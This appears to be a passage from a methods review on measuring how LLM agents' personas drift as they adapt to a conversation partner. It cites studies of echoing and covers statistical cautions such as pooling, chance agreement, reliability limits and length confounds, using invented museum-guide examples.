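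*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) combines changes in language and changes in role in one measure. Models acted as customers and sellers in more than 2,500 conversations, and a GPT-4o judge looked for echoing, which could mean taking on the partner's language, its goals or both. In one example, a customer's agent starts to talk and behave like the hotel it is supposed to bargain with. The judge found echoing in 5–70% of conversations, depending on the model and the setting. A customer who only sounds like a hotel clerk and one who starts selling rooms could both count as echoing, so the rate can't show whether taking on the partner's language leads to taking on its goals, or the reverse.

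Shekkizhar and colleagues also made agents state their role in a separate field with every message, which reduced echoing to about 9%. Measuring function words and formality in those conversations would show whether the agents still adopted their partners' style while keeping their roles. If they did, adopting a partner's style and losing a role would be clearly separable. Luo and Laban changed how they presented the conversation history to models, which reduced both echoing and the drift in answers to persona questions. But a change in labelling could affect both directly, without either causing the other.

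Two studies compare word counts with judges but don't measure entrainment. *Can LLM Agents Maintain a Persona in Discourse?* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) is one of them. In it, GPT-4o debated three other models. A LIWC analysis matched GPT-4o's assigned agreeableness in 68% and 65% of cases with two partners, but in only 52% with the third, a DeepSeek model. GPT-4o may have adapted to DeepSeek's language, but nobody compared the two speakers' texts. DeepSeek also followed the instructions poorly and wrote turns of very uneven length.

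In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) gave one agent a personality and its partner none, then had them do four tasks. In a friendly chat, LIWC measured positive-emotion words at a rate of 10.3 for agreeable agents and 4.6 for disagreeable ones. In an angry dispute over a refund, the two rates were identical. An LLM judge, however, found that personality differences in general were weaker in the dispute than in the chat. The judge knew the task, while LIWC counts words without context. Han and colleagues interpret the changes between tasks as adaptation to the situation rather than inconsistency, though they leave open whether such changes work as they do in people.

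### Testing agreement on the same turns

To test directly whether entrainment weakens the persona, the researcher gives every reply both a style-based entrainment score and a persona score. The entrainment score should be the partner-specific increment. The two scores have different units, so a correlation is the natural way to compare them. The correlation should be negative if entrainment weakens the persona.

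The comparison also depends on which persona-consistency score is used. In open-ended conversations, *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* found that its prompt-to-line and line-to-line scores agreed strongly with each other, but less strongly with its question-and-answer score. If the three scores differ, an entrainment metric can't agree closely with all of them.

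#### Differences between dialogues and changes within them

Pooling all turns can give a misleading correlation. The table shows invented scores for a museum guide's first three replies to each of three visitors.

| Visitor | Entrainment | Persona score |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about the exhibits | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 8.0, 8.5, 9.0 |
| Chats casually | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 6.0, 6.5, 7.0 |
| Jokes and teases the guide | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 4.0, 4.5, 5.0 |

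Across all nine replies, the correlation between entrainment and persona consistency is −0.84. Within each dialogue it is +1, meaning that replies with more entrainment also fit the persona better. The negative correlation comes entirely from differences between the visitors. Joking may increase entrainment and also make it harder to stay in role.

Drift is a change within a dialogue, so the researcher should subtract each dialogue's average from both scores before correlating them. The correlation between the dialogue averages is a separate result that may help predict which conversations will go badly. As with trends over time, the researcher should estimate uncertainty by resampling whole dialogues.

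The two scores can also correlate within a dialogue only because both change over time. If entrainment rises steadily while the persona fades for an unrelated reason, the correlation will be strongly negative. Adding the turn number to a regression removes these trends, but it also removes any gradual effect of entrainment on the persona. Rewriting the visitor's messages in another style avoids the problem, because the researcher can see whether the rewrite changes one score or both.

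#### Agreement beyond chance

Some measures give a yes or no instead of a number. Suppose an entrainment metric and a persona judge each flag 10 of 100 replies, with five replies flagged by both. The two agree on 90 replies, but they would have agreed on about 82 if they had flagged replies at random. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two raters, expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible, which here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

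Correcting for chance agreement also makes published figures easier to compare. Shekkizhar and colleagues report 91.1% agreement between their judge and people on 150 conversations, half with echoing and half without. Chance agreement in such a sample is 50%, so kappa is about 0.82. Reusens and colleagues report a kappa of 0.68 between GPT-4o and manual labels for 100 examples. Among the five judges that Bhandari and colleagues used, Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.25 to 0.70 for openness but only from 0.10 to 0.29 for extraversion. A study that relied on the extraversion ratings could easily miss a real link with entrainment.

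#### How unreliable scores limit the correlation

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that isn't noise. If the noise in two scores is independent, the strongest correlation we can expect between them is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the entrainment metric has a reliability of 0.8 and the persona score has a reliability of 0.5, that limit is √0.40, or about 0.63, even if the underlying quantities are perfectly correlated. An observed correlation of −0.30 would then imply an underlying correlation of about −0.47.

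These values are realistic. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (Nagao, Terao and colleagues, 2026), two LLM judges rated personality traits in the same 1,080 English dialogues. Their ratings correlated at 0.90 for neuroticism but 0.50 for agreeableness. This correlation is a rough estimate of one judge's reliability.

Despite the low correlation for agreeableness, the judges gave similar ratings. Their average ratings for each condition typically differed by 0.30 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.57 for extraversion, where the correlation was 0.82. The agents probably sounded agreeable in most dialogues, so the ratings varied too little to correlate strongly. A high correlation was easier to reach for neuroticism because some prompts specifically asked for a neurotic character. A study of a single persona has even less variation, so its reliability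 may be lower than these figures suggest.

A change in score is often less reliable than the scores themselves. If the first and last scores in a dialogue each have a reliability of 0.8, vary equally and correlate at 0.6, the reliability of the change is (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6), or 0.5. Averaging the scores from several turns at each end makes the change more reliable. To check the reliability of an entrainment metric, the researcher can calculate it separately from the odd and even sentences of each reply and repeat the random draws for its baseline. For the persona score, a second judge is the best check, although the two judges may share a bias, because scoring twice with the same judge measures only that judge's random variation.

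A comparison between two scores is also less informative when one of them barely varies. Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *PersonaFactory*, rewrote users' messages in the style of invented people. An LLM judge decided that 96.6% of the conversations kept the users' intent and 67.1% adopted the new style. With so few failures of intent, the correlation between the two verdicts could only have been between −0.13 and 0.27. The paper reports that 64.9% passed both, which implies a correlation close to zero, but this is weak evidence that style and content are independent. A stricter check found that only about three in four user messages kept exactly the same request, so a stricter score would have varied more. Persona-consistency scores have the same problem when the judge passes nearly every reply.

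### Holding reply length constant

If an entrainment metric and a judge both react to length, their errors are not independent, and the two scores can correlate for that reason alone. Suppose that, across a guide's replies, entrainment and the persona score correlate at −0.50, entrainment and length at 0.60, and the persona score and length at −0.60. A partial correlation estimates the relationship among replies of the same length:

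partial correlation = (r₁ − r₂ × r₃) / √[(1 − r₂²) × (1 − r₃²)]

Here r₁ is the correlation between entrainment and the persona score, and r₂ and r₃ are their correlations with length. The product of r₂ and r₃ is −0.36, so the adjusted correlation is (−0.50 + 0.36) / 0.64, or about −0.22. The adjustment reduces the variation the two scores share from 25% (the square of −0.50) to about 5%.

This adjustment is right if reply length varies for reasons unrelated to entrainment, for example because some visitors ask about three jars at once, and longer answers score differently on both measures. It removes too much if longer replies are a form of entrainment. A visitor who writes long messages may lead the guide to write long replies, and the guide may then fill the extra space with invented details about its career. Holding length constant would then hide the damage that entrainment did to the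 persona by lengthening the replies.

Adjusting for reply length can also create a correlation. Suppose replies get longer either because the guide is matching a talkative visitor or because it is slipping back into the style of a chatty assistant. Among replies of equal length, those that match the visitor less must have slipped more, so matching and slipping will appear negatively correlated even if they are unrelated.

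A researcher should therefore report both −0.50 and −0.22 and state the assumption each one requires. Scripted short and long versions of the visitor's questions can help decide between them. If the guide's replies don't get longer in response to the longer questions, the adjusted figure is easier to defend.

Cutting all texts to the same length is an alternative to the formula. Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026), in *Back in Style*, tested how well software could distinguish the personas of simulated customers by their writing. Across the five service agents the customers talked to, average conversation length correlated at 0.79 with how distinguishable the personas were. With only five data points, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3 to nearly 1. Konnelly and colleagues also compared two ways of describing the personas, where they could control for length by cutting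 every sample to as few as 150 characters. The better description kept its overall advantage.

### Four ways a guide's reply can turn out

Disagreement between the two kinds of score is often informative. When the casual visitor asks about the big jar, the museum guide's manner may or may not shift toward the visitor's, and its persona content (facts, aims and role) may or may not change. Only manner changed in the casual reply, and only content changed in the role-breaking reply, where the guide claimed in formal language to be a visitor. If neither changes, the guide might answer, "The large vessel held wine at banquets. I show it on every tour." If both change, it might write, "its for wine i think, im just visiting too".

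| What moves | Style entrainment | Score for facts and role | If the persona doesn't specify manner | If formal speech is part of the persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Low | High | No drift | No drift |
| Manner | High | High | Entrainment without drift | Drift in manner |
| Content | Low | Low | Drift that the entrainment metric misses | The same |
| Both | High | Low | Drift in content, along with entrainment | Drift in both |

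A single overall persona score can't separate style from content, and personality ratings have a similar weakness. When Nagao and colleagues told agents to write in an emotional or a rational style, judges' ratings of conscientiousness and agreeableness changed substantially, so these ratings can fall when only style has changed.

The correlation between the two scores also depends on how often each case occurs. If 100 replies include 40 where neither manner nor content shifts, 40 where both shift, ten where only manner shifts and ten where only content shifts, high entrainment and low content scores correlate at 0.6. If each of the four cases occurs 25 times, the correlation is zero. A result from one model or type of visitor may therefore not apply to another. If a model never breaks its role, any correlation must come from noise or from the judge's reaction to manner.

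When formal speech is part of the persona, a consistency score that includes manner of speaking has to fall as the guide becomes casual. A strong negative correlation between entrainment and consistency then follows from the definitions and doesn't show that the guide has become less consistent in its facts or role. Konnelly and colleagues go further and define a persona entirely by its style, such as how often it hedges, asks questions or uses polite phrases. For such a persona, any lasting change in those habits counts as drift, whatever caused it.

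Someone who wants to prevent the drift still needs to know its cause, which isn't always the partner. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), models instructed to be cold became warmer over long conversations, and sarcastic ones became less hostile. Both moved toward the models' default behavior. If the partner writes warmly, this could be mistaken for adaptation. The casual museum visitor is a better test because chat models are fairly formal by default.

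A persona can also include a tendency to adapt. Konnelly and colleagues' specification for an anxious customer includes a setting for how readily the character converges with the other speaker. If the museum instructed its guide to match each visitor's tone, a guide that answered a casual question formally would be out of character.
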